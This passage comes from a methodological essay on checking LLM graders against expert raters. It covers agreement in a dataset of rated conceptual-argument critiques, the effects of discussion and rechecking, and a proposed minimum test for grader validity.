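Panel members can also discuss their judgments. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed little more than half the time before discussion, and their agreement was clearly above chance only afterwards. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied this change in more detail in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, where no outcome can show who is right. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several items, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and its overall quality.

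To test the ratings, four people rated 52 critiques and two more rated some of them, all without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their ratings in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and further in writing. Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed.

The raters' first ratings differed from the panel's final average by .081 to .127, depending on the rater, on a measure that gives half its weight to the overall score. Their final ratings differed by .058 to .069. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by .169. The average includes each rater's own final scores, so the raters look somewhat closer to it than an outsider with the same opinions would.

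Many of the large disagreements arose because raters read the position or critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail in a refutation. Disagreements about correctness often arose because someone had misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims were true, and these were easy to resolve. In one case, raters largely agreed on a critique's strength even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Three large disagreements remained: one over interpretation, one over how convincing a thought experiment was, and one over whether the position had already allowed for the objection.

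Rechecking, like discussion, brought ratings closer together. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, rechecked most of her test ratings before the meetings. Their distance from the eventual average fell from .123 to .077, most of the way to the range of the final ratings. Some of her first ratings dated from earlier versions of the rubric, so this may overstate the effect of rechecking. Still, a developer who can't assemble a panel may get much of the benefit by asking the expert to recheck her own ratings.

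GPT-5's error also varied with the target. It was .206 against Cooper's first ratings and .169 against the panel's final average, though the margins of error overlap.

#### Ratings checked against graders

Cooper could see the best LLM graders' verdicts when she rechecked her test ratings. In the wider dataset, she also reviewed the ratings on which she and the strongest graders disagreed most. Such a review can catch real mistakes, but when Cooper and a grader misread a critique in the same way, their ratings agree and nothing prompts her to look again. Corrections will therefore tend to raise her agreement with the graders, even if the graders' explanations never persuade her of anything false.

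Cooper's impression was that seeing the graders' verdicts helped little compared with rechecking. The dataset also keeps every original rating, so researchers can avoid the problem. Caspar Oesterheld also rated 209 of the critiques. His ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by .139, and GPT-5's differed from them by .208. This comparison may make graders look slightly worse than they are, because the team deliberately added some critiques on which strong graders disagreed.

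### A minimum test

A developer should choose the target before building the grader, then set aside cases that nobody will use to write or revise the prompt. The expert should judge these cases without seeing the grader's verdicts. If she later corrects any of her judgments, the developer should keep both versions and report how well the grader agrees with each.

She should also judge some of the cases again a few weeks later, in a new order and without seeing her earlier verdicts. This takes more cases than developers usually allow. If her true retest correlation is .64, repeating 50 cases will typically give an estimated ceiling between .66 and .88, while repeating 200 narrows the range to between .74 and .85. Relabelling a tenth of 50 samples, as some guides suggest, gives five cases and almost no information about the ceiling. The grader needs repeat runs too. In the Thai bar study, three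 graders ran repeatedly at their least random setting. One was almost perfectly consistent, with an alpha of .998, but another reached only .877.

The set should include many cases where the cues conflict, such as an accurate but confusing answer beside a clear one with a mistake. The developer should report results on these cases separately, because easy cases can hide a grader's wrong weights, as the 12 undisputed bar answers did for Kimi K2.6. If there are several experts, the developer should also report the grader's agreement with each of them, so that an average doesn't hide a minority view.

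To find out whether a grader misreads cues or weights them wrongly, the developer asks the expert to score each rubric item as well as give an overall verdict. The developer then estimates the expert's and the grader's weights from other cases and computes totals from different combinations of their item scores and weights. Suppose the expert's item scores and weights predict her fresh verdicts at .75. If substituting the grader's item scores lowers this to .55, while substituting only its weights lowers it to .73, the developer should first work on how the grader reads the cues.

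Some items need to be combined before this comparison makes sense. Cooper and Lukas Finnveden each gave the same critique of approval voting an overall score of .35, but Cooper scored it .50 for centrality and .67 for strength, while Finnveden scored it .34 and .94. Their apparent disagreement on both items nearly disappears when centrality is multiplied by strength, because a critique can often count as either a weak attack on a central point or a strong attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare the products.

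Experts should judge the cases before they state their weights. In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* (1983), 33 students rated 50 imaginary power plants and other utility projects and described their strategy, then did both again two weeks later. Students who rated the projects before describing their strategy generally gave more stable descriptions than those who described it first.

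The developer also has to decide whether the grader must match the expert's scores or only put cases in the same order. In the conceptual-arguments dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques in an order closer to Cooper's than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did, but its scores were further from hers. Using the wrong part of the scale does no harm if the grader only picks the better of two answers, but it does if the grader applies a pass mark.

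Where outcomes exist, the developer should score both the expert and the grader against them on the same cases. Outcomes are often missing for rejected cases, as they were for the defendants whom judges kept in jail. A funder could obtain some of these outcomes by supporting a few randomly chosen proposals that the expert or the grader had turned down and recording how they did.
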